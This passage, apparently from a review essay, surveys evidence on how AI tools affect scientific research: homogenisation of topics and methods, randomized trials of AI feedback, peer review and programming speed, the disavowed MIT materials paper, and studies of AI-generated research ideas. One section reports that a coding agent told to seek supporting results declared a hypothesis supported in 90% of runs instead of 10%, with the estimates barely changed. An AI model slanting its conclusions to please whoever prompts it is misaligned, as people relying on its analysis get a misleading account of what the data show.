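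Hoelzemann and colleagues took evidence from real research on the genes that cause disease. A 1982 study found a moderate link between one gene and Tangier disease, which causes extremely low HDL cholesterol. This drew attention away from other candidates, and scientists identified the real cause only in 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, which affects the colon, found only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991, eight years before that of Tangier disease, although similar numbers of papers had been published on the two diseases.

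Across several thousand diseases, those with a moderately promising gene by 2000 were 10.5 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than those with only weak leads. The difference was 16.5 points for diseases that few scientists studied (the paper's abstract gives 16), and there was no clear difference for diseases that many studied. Among diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, it came later for those with a promising early lead. Some diseases with such a lead may have had no better gene to find, but that would not explain this delay.

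Another check uses the fact that researchers tend to study genes shared with mice first, because the experiments are cheaper. For some diseases, more of these genes happen to be moderately promising. By this method, the chance of a breakthrough falls by 60 percentage points, but this is probably an overestimate, because the comparison group includes diseases that had already had their breakthrough by 2000.

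Competition reduces the streetlight effect in the gem game, but it can make research less adventurous in Bazzichi and colleagues' model of firms. The results differ because rivals affect rewards at different times. In the gem game, latecomers to a crowded mountain earn nothing, so players have a reason to look elsewhere. The streetlight effect disappeared when only one player could profit from each mountain. In the model of firms, rivals cut short the reward for exploring after a firm has made a discovery.

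None of this evidence comes from AI, but it suggests two effects to look for. AI trained on uneven data could keep pointing researchers towards moderately promising projects. A tool that makes predictions across a whole field could do the opposite, and Hoelzemann and colleagues give AlphaFold as an example. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) points out that wide coverage may still not spread research evenly, because AlphaFold can replace some experiments while making others easier.

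### Uniform methods and illusions of understanding

Researchers in the streetlight model know that they are neglecting other projects. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, worry that scientists who use AI may not notice. They compare science to a farm that grows a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to pests and disease. AI tools make some kinds of research faster and cheaper, so more scientists do them, and other methods become rarer. If an error affects the dominant method, few scientists are left using methods that would expose it.

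Messeri and Crockett think the human sciences are especially at risk. Some researchers have proposed replacing human participants with language models that simulate their answers. Simulated participants suit questions whose answers can be quantified, and are less useful where context and personal experience matter. Similarly, when online studies became popular in social science, questionnaires became more common than measurements of behaviour because they are easy to put online.

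Messeri and Crockett's second concern is a loss of variety among the people doing research. Scientists with different backgrounds tend to choose different questions and notice different mistakes. AI reflects its developers' outlook and its training data, but scientists may treat it as neutral and use it for work that people with different views used to do.

The result could be what Messeri and Crockett call an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists mistake the hypotheses AI can test for all testable hypotheses. The four ecologists with automatic cameras could easily have this illusion, because each has broadened her own work while their field has narrowed. Scientists may also overestimate how deeply they understand something. A model can predict an outcome accurately without representing its causes, and scientists may mistake the prediction for an explanation.

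The evidence is stronger for overestimating depth than for overestimating breadth. In experiments, people who searched the internet for explanations overestimated what they knew themselves, and so did students who answered test questions with AI assistance. Messeri and Crockett expect the illusion of breadth to occur as AI spreads. Hao and colleagues report that collective breadth has shrunk in AI-assisted research, but that alone doesn't show that scientists are mistaken about it. A direct test would be to ask scientists how the range of topics in their field has changed and compare their answers with publication records.

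Messeri and Crockett consider the risk low when researchers use AI for routine work or for tasks they could do themselves, such as writing code they already know how to write, and they don't argue that scientists should avoid it. But even competent use leaves a danger to science as a whole, because the time AI saves still gives everyone a reason to adopt the same methods.

The economists' models offer some counterarguments to Messeri and Crockett, though they were not written as replies. Gans's model predicts more adventurous research if AI can bridge wide enough gaps, even though everyone uses the same tool. The streetlight model also shows that research can narrow even when scientists are under no illusion about what they are missing. In that case, making them aware of the problem, which Messeri and Crockett consider crucial, would not help. They would need better rewards for exploring,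 or data that also covered neglected projects.

Acemoglu et al. (2026) provide some support for the worry about lost understanding. In their model, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows. AI agents that give good advice improve decisions today but weaken the incentive to work things out. If people readily cut back their own effort, advice above a certain level of accuracy can tip the economy into losing its collective knowledge. Fixing AI's mistakes would therefore not solve this problem and could make it worse.

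## Controlled experiments on research tasks

Experimenters avoid the selection problem by randomly assigning who gets to use AI. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar in skill and enthusiasm, so any later difference is probably due to AI or chance. Most of these experiments cover a single stage of research, and several used models that are now well out of date.

### Feedback on 31,000 manuscripts

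In the largest experiment, *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected preprints posted between January and June 2024. Within each of 150 fields, they picked about half the papers at random and emailed the authors a private link to comments from a 2024 language model. The comments included a review of the paper, alternative titles and a grammar check. Scientists whose papers weren't picked weren't contacted. One automated procedure produced all the comments, so their quality didn't depend on how well a scientist could write instructions for a chatbot.

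The emails went out in June and August 2024. Wang and colleagues excluded the papers that authors had already revised by then, about 10% of the total, because the feedback could not have caused those changes. That left 31,020 papers by more than 45,000 authors.

Over the next month, authors who had been sent comments posted 44 revised versions per 1,000 papers, compared with 39 in the other group. The rate was 12.55% higher, but the difference amounts to one extra revision per 200 papers, or about 80 in the whole experiment. If the feedback had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

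The effect of reading the comments is probably larger, because the comparison includes authors who never opened the link. If only a quarter opened it and the rest were unaffected, the effect on those who did would be four times as large, or one extra revision for every 50 papers. But some authors may have revised their papers just because an email reminded them of the work. Wang and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, partly because of what the authors changed.

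Software compared the old and new versions of each paper. Corrections of language, typos and formatting were about equally common in both groups. Substantive changes, particularly those about novelty and ethics, seemed more common among authors who received feedback, but this analysis was exploratory and the evidence is weak. It also counted revisions without measuring whether the papers improved.

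Less established authors responded most. Revisions rose by 19.9% for papers whose authors all worked in countries where English is not an official language, and by 26.4% for papers with relatively few references. They rose by 18.9% for authors early in their careers and by 20.2% for those with a low h-index, a score that combines how many papers a scientist has written with how often others cite them. Wang and colleagues found no clear effect in the opposite groups. They suggest that AI feedback most helps scientists who have few colleagues to criticise their drafts.

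This explanation is plausible, but a clear effect in one group and an unclear one in another don't prove that the two groups differ. The four categories also overlap, so the four results are not independent evidence. A young scientist, for example, usually has a low h-index.

The emails also had a small lasting effect. Among authors whose earlier papers showed little sign of AI use, the estimated share of AI-written text in later abstracts was 15.0% for those who had received feedback and 14.2% for the others. Detection software makes mistakes, but it should make them equally often in both groups.

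Wang and colleagues worry that criticism will become more uniform if many researchers rely on similar models for it, a concern close to Messeri and Crockett's about uniform methods. The experiment did not test whether this happens. Repeating it today might give a larger effect, because models have improved, or a smaller one, because many authors in the comparison group would already have asked a model for comments.

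### Checking published research

Checking someone else's results takes research skill and, unlike most research, has a known right answer. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026; working paper 2025) used this task to compare human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams.

At seven events between February and November 2024, 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, worked in 103 teams. Each team received an article from a leading social science journal, along with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors in the code, and propose and run two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a finding holds up.

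Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to work entirely through ChatGPT and promised not to read the article, code or data themselves. ChatGPT ran mainly on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship models at the time.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
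| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Ran at least one good robustness check | 94% | 94% | 57% |

AI assistance brought no measurable advantage, but the numbers are small. A rough calculation from the number of successful teams suggests that assistance could have lowered the success rate by as much as 15 percentage points or raised it by as much as 10.

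Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors, meaning errors that could affect an article's conclusions. The difference is clear in Brodeur and colleagues' main statistical model (p = 0.006) but borderline in a plain comparison of averages (p = 0.049). Much of it comes from the human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata. People with ChatGPT may have read the code less carefully. Alternatively, as Brodeur and colleagues point out, researchers proud of their coding may have tried harder when they couldn't share responsibility with an AI.

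AI-assisted teams took an average of 11 minutes longer than human-only teams to reproduce the results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In focus groups held in April 2025, members of AI-assisted teams nevertheless said that AI had sped up their work.

Brodeur and colleagues consider the 37% success rate of AI-led teams a lower bound on what AI could do. The figure is certainly out of date, because their participants had to pass files and code back and forth through a chat window, whereas an AI agent can run the code, read the error message and try again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report fast progress on skills that matter for AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). But when Hong, at the research institute Epoch AI, tried six newer models on tasks taken from the institute's own work, none met the standard it expects of employees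 (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

### Peer review and laboratory work

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared two rules for reviewers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers and had nearly 18,000 reviewers. The conservative rule banned language models. The permissive rule allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Where authors and reviewers were willing to accept either rule, the experimenters assigned one at random. Reviewers chose their own models, so the results reflect tools in use in 2026.

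The rule made almost no difference to decisions. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under one rule and 26.5% under the other, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviews under the permissive rule were 5.5% to 7% longer, and the senior reviewers who oversaw the process rated them slightly better, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

These figures compare reviewers by the rule they were given, but many under the ban used a language model anyway. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of them admitted doing so, while 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive rule said they had used one. If those percentages hold for everyone in the experiment, the rule changed the behaviour of only about 69% of reviewers. The effect of using a model would then be about 1.4 times the difference between the two groups, so using one would make reviews perhaps 8% to 10% longer and still leave decisions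 almost unchanged.

The extent of rule-breaking is uncertain. Software that detects AI-written text classified only 52.2% of reviews under the ban as written by people, so either more reviewers used AI than admitted it or the software makes many mistakes. Under the permissive rule, 36.5% of reviewers reported at least one forbidden use. Reviewers who used language models said they saved time, but the experiment did not measure how long reviewing took.

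Kim and colleagues also describe a randomised study by Thakkar and colleagues in which AI commented on reviewers' drafts for another machine-learning conference, ICLR 2025. The study covered more than 20,000 reviews. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and assessors who did not know which version they were reading found them more informative. The response was far larger than in Wang and colleagues' experiment, probably because the comments arrived while the reviewers were still working rather than months after they had finished.

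There is less experimental evidence on physical laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025. After eight weeks, 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without had achieved the main outcome, not a significant difference (p = 0.759). But only nine people succeeded, so the data are compatible with AI doing anything from greatly reducing the success rate to more than doubling it. The trial is also weak evidence about experienced scientists, who already have the manual skills that novices lack.

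### Programmers who felt faster

The best-known evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them comes from programming, which is a large part of many scientists' work. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintain large open-source projects. According to METR's summary on the mathematics website 3Blue1Brown, the programmers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

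The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and outside experts predicted cuts of 38% to 39%. Instead, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, of 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, the programmers overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points, which implies they believed it had saved them roughly a fifth of their time.

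This is a serious problem for surveys that ask scientists how much time AI saves. To answer, a scientist has to compare how long her work took with a guess about how long it would have taken without AI. METR's programmers were in a better position to judge, because they had just done similar tasks with and without AI, and they still got the direction of the effect wrong. The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported saving nearly seven hours a week, or about 17% of a 40-hour week. An error less than half the size of the programmers' would eliminate that saving.

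The scientists may still be right. They do different work from METR's programmers, and most of them know their tools better than people did in early 2025. The programmers were also experts on their own code, where an assistant has least to add. But the trial shows that a reported saving can't be taken at face value, even when nearly everyone reports one.

Time saved can also overstate the benefit of AI when people spend that time on less important work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, more than half of them researchers or academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. One explanation is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that adds little to the project. METR's own staff, who knew about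 the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents. Ten of the original programmers took part, along with 47 new ones.

| Period and group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
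| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later figures suggest that AI had started to save time, although both intervals include zero. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider the figures unreliable because selection bias had returned. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks they would not want to do without AI.

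Random assignment can't correct for tasks that programmers hold back, because it applies only to the tasks they submit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. If she holds back those three, the experiment will correctly measure a saving of 10% on the tasks it covers, but across all ten tasks AI saves her 31%. METR therefore thinks its later estimates of the time saved are probably too low. Timing the tasks had also become difficult, since programmers often worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

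One solution is to give everyone the same task and compare AI models with each other instead of comparing AI with no AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published in November, describes a pilot of this design. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model, and METR randomly gave them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

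Nobody has to work without AI in this design, so fewer people have a reason to decline to take part. But it measures only the advantage of one model over another. If Opus 4.6 slowed people down compared with working without AI, some of Fable 5's advantage would only offset that slowdown. The task also has a score that a computer can calculate, unlike many research tasks.

### The disavowed study of materials discovery

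None of these experiments measured whether AI helps professional scientists make more discoveries. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper that economists thought for a few months had measured this. It was about an AI tool for discovering new materials. According to the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a large American firm had introduced the tool at random among 1,018 scientists.

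The paper claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and that patent filings rose by 39%. It also claimed that the output of the best scientists nearly doubled while the bottom third gained little, that AI automated 57% of the work of generating ideas, and that 82% of the scientists became less satisfied with their jobs.

The paper probably attracted attention because it seemed to combine random assignment with real scientists, a real firm and commercially important results, and because it covered both output and the division of work. According to Futurism, *The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* all reported on it.

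In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science raised concerns about the paper with two MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, according to TechCrunch's *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI’s productivity benefits*. The economists alerted the university, which began a confidential review in early February. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record*, published on 16 May 2025, states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT asked the preprint archive to mark the paper as withdrawn and contacted the journal to which Toner-Rodgers had submitted it. The university did not disclose what the review had found, citing student privacy law, but said that the author was no longer at MIT.

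None of the paper's findings, including the 44% figure, can therefore be used as evidence. For example, its claim that the best scientists gained most is no reason to doubt Wang and colleagues' finding that less established authors responded most to feedback. Acemoglu and Autor publicly disavowed the paper because it was already influencing discussions and projections of AI's effect on science, so older reviews and forecasts may still depend on it. The disavowal also leaves a gap in the evidence, because the other experiments all tested language models, and a specialised model in a working laboratory could have quite different effects.

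### Longer trials

A one-day experiment can measure how quickly someone finishes a task, but not whether their research goes faster overall. If the next stage is a bottleneck, finishing one task sooner may only mean that more work waits there. A short experiment also misses the months it takes to learn a tool well and any skills people lose by relying on it. The most important limitation is that most experimenters assign the task, so they can't observe which questions scientists would choose for themselves. Experiments on the novelty of research ideas come closer to observing that choice, but participants rarely have to pursue the ideas they choose.

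Some longer trials are under way, including Anthropic's experiment with its coding agent. Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla (2026) have registered a trial, *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being*, that runs from February 2026 to June 2028. They plan to recruit 128 economists, mainly doctoral students and junior women. Half will use a specialised tool that gives detailed feedback on papers, and the rest will get feedback from a general-purpose AI. The main outcomes are the number of papers submitted and published, job satisfaction, and satisfaction with work-life balance.

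Because both groups have AI, the trial can show only whether the specialised tool is better than the general one. With only 64 people in each group, it can also reliably detect only a difference of at least half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary). If economists at this stage submitted an average of three papers in two years, with a standard deviation of two, the tool would have to add an average of one paper per person for the trial to reliably detect its effect. Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla calculate that they would need 786 people to detect a small effect.

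Huang, Long and Pi (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity*, registered a larger but much shorter study at Peking University, planned for October to December 2025. About 400 economics students were to write research proposals in three sessions of up to two hours each. The first session would be without AI, to measure each student's initial ability. Half the students could use AI in the second, and some would then receive ten minutes of training before the third. Huang and colleagues aim to test whether stronger or weaker students benefit more, and whether experience with AI weakens people's own creativity. The registry lists no results yet.

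Neither registration lists range of topics as an outcome, and Huang and colleagues assign the topics themselves. Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla could still examine breadth, since their participants choose their own research and will have two years of papers to compare. But with 128 economists working on different subjects, they could show only whether individuals had broadened or narrowed their work. To measure collective breadth, an experimenter would have to give AI to some whole fields and not others.

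## Controlled experiments on research ideas

Judging an idea takes far less work than carrying it out, so experimenters can compare many ideas at once. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Of these, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, with some doing both. A system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of mid-2024, wrote ideas on the same seven topics. All the ideas were about better ways to instruct language models. Software rewrote every proposal in the same style so that the writing wouldn't reveal whether the idea came from a person or the system.

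On a scale of 1 to 10, reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84, a difference too large to be due to chance. For feasibility, the AI's ideas averaged 6.34 and the experts' 6.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The experts probably did not submit their best ideas. Most thought of an idea on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their past ideas, while the AI's entries were the highest-ranked of a very large number. Reviewers also disagreed a lot. When half of them sorted ideas into the best and worst quarters, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

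The system wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic. Although its instructions included the titles of earlier ideas and a request to avoid repeating them, only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct. Two ideas counted as duplicates if their embeddings had a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Two hundred ideas are plenty for one scientist, but a whole field asking the same model about the same topic could use them up quickly.

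### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

A research proposal can sound good but fail when carried out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. Of these ideas, 24 came from AI and 19 from experts. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. New reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, then scored the results.

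| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Expert ideas before | Expert ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. The experts' ideas ended with higher scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The follow-up therefore found that the AI's ideas no longer had an advantage, but it did not show that the experts' ideas were better.

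Reviewers of the original proposals had often assumed that a method would work, whereas the later reviewers could see whether it did. In six AI proposals, the researchers also replaced expensive steps, such as hiring native speakers to rate a model's answers, with automatic scoring, but leaving these ideas out didn't change the conclusions. Scores before and after testing were only weakly related in most cases, so a high score for an untested idea is weak evidence that it is good, whether a person or an AI thought of it.

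Scientists are more likely to develop an idea with AI than to take one ready-made. For *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) collected 70 one-page proposals from student teams, some made up only of people and others of people working with AI. Human reviewers scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.31 lower to 0.40 higher. The two kinds of team worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so differences between questions could be hiding an effect of AI. The study also compared AI with a human partner, and matching a human partner is harder than improving on a student working alone.

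GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.18 points higher than the others on overall quality, while the human reviewers scored the two groups almost the same. Studies that use one language model to score the ideas of another may therefore give AI higher scores than experts would.

### Better stories that were more alike

The best-known experiment on whether AI makes people's ideas more similar used fiction. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence adventure story. Some had no AI, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories.

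Access to five AI-generated ideas raised the ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness, which included how publishable a story seemed, by 9.0%. Less creative writers gained the most. But access to AI also made each story more like the average of the others in its group. The increase was about a tenth of the range of similarity among stories written without AI. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI while the stories as a whole become less varied.

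The same thing could happen in science. Suppose ten scientists each pick one of 100 topics at random. The chance that all ten miss a particular topic is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, so on average they cover 100 × (1 − 0.904), or about 9.6 topics. If a shared tool leads them all to choose at random from the same ten topics, they cover an average of 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5.

Suppose each of the tool's ten topics is worth 20% more than an ordinary one, and a second study of the same topic adds nothing. The total value to the field still falls from 9.6 to 7.8. The tool's topics would have to be worth about 47% more than ordinary ones to make up for the overlap.

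The scientists may not notice a problem. If those who come second on a topic receive 79% of the credit, as Hill and Stein estimate for citations, the average scientist's credit rises from 0.99 to 1.11. Everyone therefore has a reason to keep using the tool, even though the field gets less from their work. In reality, a second study is often useful as a check on the first, which makes the loss smaller.

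The gap widens as more people use the tool:

| | Topics covered by 10 scientists | Topics covered by 100 scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing from 100 topics | 9.6 | 63 |
| Drawing from 10 topics | 6.5 | 10 |

Doshi and Hauser's fiction writers stayed close to the idea the AI gave them, and a scientist could do the same with a suggested hypothesis. The pattern also appears with more practical ideas. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), potential customers rated product ideas by whether they would buy the product. The AI's ideas were seven times as likely as people's to rank in the top 10%, but they varied less as a set.

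The comparison is doubtful in other respects. Every writer who asked for help on a given setting sent GPT-4 the same fixed request, while scientists can describe their own data, equipment and earlier results. Scientists, unlike the writers, also have a reason to avoid crowded topics, because they get more credit for being first. And since a research idea has to work, several scientists may settle on the same hypothesis because the evidence points to it.

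### Variety in newer models' research ideas

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, tested how varied AI-generated research ideas are. They took the central puzzles from 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses without seeing the authors' own. Chat models, which answer straight away, tended to propose similar hypotheses. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, proposed a wider range, with no significant difference in variety from the human authors' hypotheses.

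Predictions that an expected effect doesn't exist remained rare. Scientists had made them in 0.8% of papers, and every model made them less often. In 90.6% of the cases where scientists had made such a prediction, none of the models did.

The result for reasoning models is encouraging because it shows that they can give varied answers to varied questions. But human authors had already chosen the puzzles, so the result doesn't show whether the models would choose varied questions themselves.

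Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) reached a less favourable result in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. For each of 11,683 published papers, they gave nine models the titles and abstracts of a few earlier papers that had probably inspired it, and asked for a new idea. Software then classified each idea by the gap it addressed and the kind of contribution it made. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of those in the published papers. The researchers who wrote the published papers more often changed something specific, for example by replacing one part of a method or separating two mechanisms that others had treated as one.

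Reasoning made the problem worse in both models tested, raising the share of connecting ideas from 50% to 71% in a small Qwen model and from 52% to 59% in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The disagreement with Bao and colleagues probably comes largely from what each group measured. Ten proposals to combine two existing methods, each about a different disease, would look varied on Bao and colleagues' measure, which largely compares subject matter, but uniform on that of Chen, Zhao and Cohan, which compares the type of idea. Reasoning may therefore widen the range of subjects in a model's hypotheses even if the model still relies on one type of idea. The task may also have encouraged proposals to combine methods, since models were asked to find gaps across several papers and connecting the papers is an obvious response. However, rewording the request made little difference, and neither did giving two of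 the models summaries of the full papers.

AI could also make methods more uniform, as Messeri and Crockett fear. To test this, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran the agents Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Human teams had already analysed the same data. Codex's choices of method were about as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code's were more varied.

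Although the agents used varied methods, their conclusions could still depend on the prompt. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed. The experiment also covers only one question, which the agents did not choose.

### Attempts to raise variety

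Better prompts improve the novelty of individual ideas more than the variety of the whole set. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts meant to steer models away from obvious solutions. Some made individual ideas more novel, but models from different companies still gave similar answers, which is a problem for anyone who consults several models to get variety. Chen, Zhao and Cohan likewise found that the ideas of a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model were more similar to each other than either was to the human idea from the same starting papers.

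Mixing models may still bring other benefits. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) reports that models score higher on a test of scientific creativity when they build on one another's suggestions than when they work alone. But scientists who all use the same combination of models could still get similar ideas.

Experiments with stories suggest that the way people use AI affects how similar their stories are. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) describes a version of Doshi and Hauser's experiment in which the AI wrote plots using ten different personas. It concludes that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same AI in the same way. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), stories had an average similarity of 0.78 when AI led the search for ideas and 0.71 when people did.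 Stories written without AI the day before averaged 0.65.

AI's effect on variety may also change over time. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) followed stories through repeated rounds. Stories from AI-only groups were the most varied at first but became less so, while stories from mixed groups of people and AI started out less varied and ended up the most varied. Doshi and Hauser's experiment had only one round, so it couldn't have shown this reversal.

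A more direct solution is to take account of what the tool has already suggested to other people. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, generated several research directions for each of 95 AI researchers from detailed profiles of their work. Their system then gave each researcher one direction, using the score

score = fit with the researcher − λ × similarity to the closest direction already given out

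where λ sets how heavily overlap counts. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a researcher has two candidates. One has a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.70 to somebody else's direction, so it scores 0.73. The other fits slightly less well, at 0.78, but has a similarity of only 0.40, so it scores 0.74 and wins.

Compared with giving everyone their best-fitting direction, this method lowered the average similarity between each direction and its nearest neighbour from 0.66 to 0.61 while keeping 99.9% of the fit. A language model scored the fit, so the researchers themselves might disagree with the scores. The method also requires a single service to keep a record of its suggestions to everyone in the field.

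There may be less overlap in practice than in the example of ten scientists. In a pilot study by Xu and colleagues, 24 researchers received suggestions based only on a short biography and the titles of their papers, and 22 of the 24 suggestions were distinct. Both repeats were between researchers in the same area, where one would expect users of a shared tool to get the same suggestions.

### Which ideas scientists would pursue

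A varied list of suggestions broadens science only if scientists act on the unusual ones. Si and colleagues assigned the ideas, so their experiment can't show which ones researchers would have picked. Bao and colleagues came closer to measuring this. They asked the scientists who wrote the preprints to rate AI hypotheses about their own puzzles and say how willing they were to pursue them, and got usable answers from 5,259.

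The scientists preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. Among the qualities they rated, a hypothesis's probability of being true mattered more than twice as much as its novelty or feasibility. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue any of the AI's hypotheses, though they rated them no lower. Bao and colleagues suggest that this filtering could narrow research even when the AI's suggestions are as varied as people's.

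Scientists' preferences for ideas close to their own work and for probable hypotheses could have different effects on the range of topics a field studies. An ecologist who picks ideas close to her own work on snails keeps snails among those topics. A preference for probable hypotheses is more likely to narrow the range, by strengthening the streetlight effect.

Saying one would pursue an idea is also easy, whereas pursuing it takes months of work and often a grant. The scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may have influenced their answers. And many scientists use AI on questions they already have instead of asking it for new ones. A better test would give an idea-generating tool to a random half of a large group of scientists, let them use or ignore its suggestions, and compare the topics of the two halves' papers several years later.

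## What publication records show about output and quality

Most experiments end long before a scientist could finish another paper, whereas publication records cover years of work. But authors rarely disclose that they used AI, so researchers have to infer it from the wording of papers. Castellacci and colleagues cite a disclosure rate of only 1.5% for medical manuscripts.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv, which mainly covers mathematics, physics and computer science. SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities, supplied 676,000, and bioRxiv, which covers biology, supplied 221,000.

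### Detecting AI-assisted writing

Language models use some words more often than people do. To find out which, Kusumegi and colleagues took abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. For each new abstract they then estimated α, the share of sentences that a language model had probably written or altered. The estimate is the value of α that makes this sum as large as possible:

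sum over all sentences of log[(1 − α)P + αQ]

P is the probability of the sentence's words in human writing, and Q is their probability in the model's writing. If two of ten sentences clearly match the model's vocabulary and the other eight clearly match human vocabulary, α is 0.2. Kusumegi and colleagues counted an abstract as AI-assisted if α was above 0.1, because abstracts above roughly that level became more common after ChatGPT's release.

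The results agree reasonably well with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector (a correlation of 0.64). But both methods detect AI-assisted writing rather than AI-assisted research, and they can count scientists as non-adopters if they edit the telltale words out of a model's draft.

Counting every author on a flagged paper as an adopter can also include people who didn't use a language model. Some biology preprints state who did the writing, and when Kusumegi and colleagues counted only the main writers as adopters, the results were similar.

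### Output after the first flagged paper

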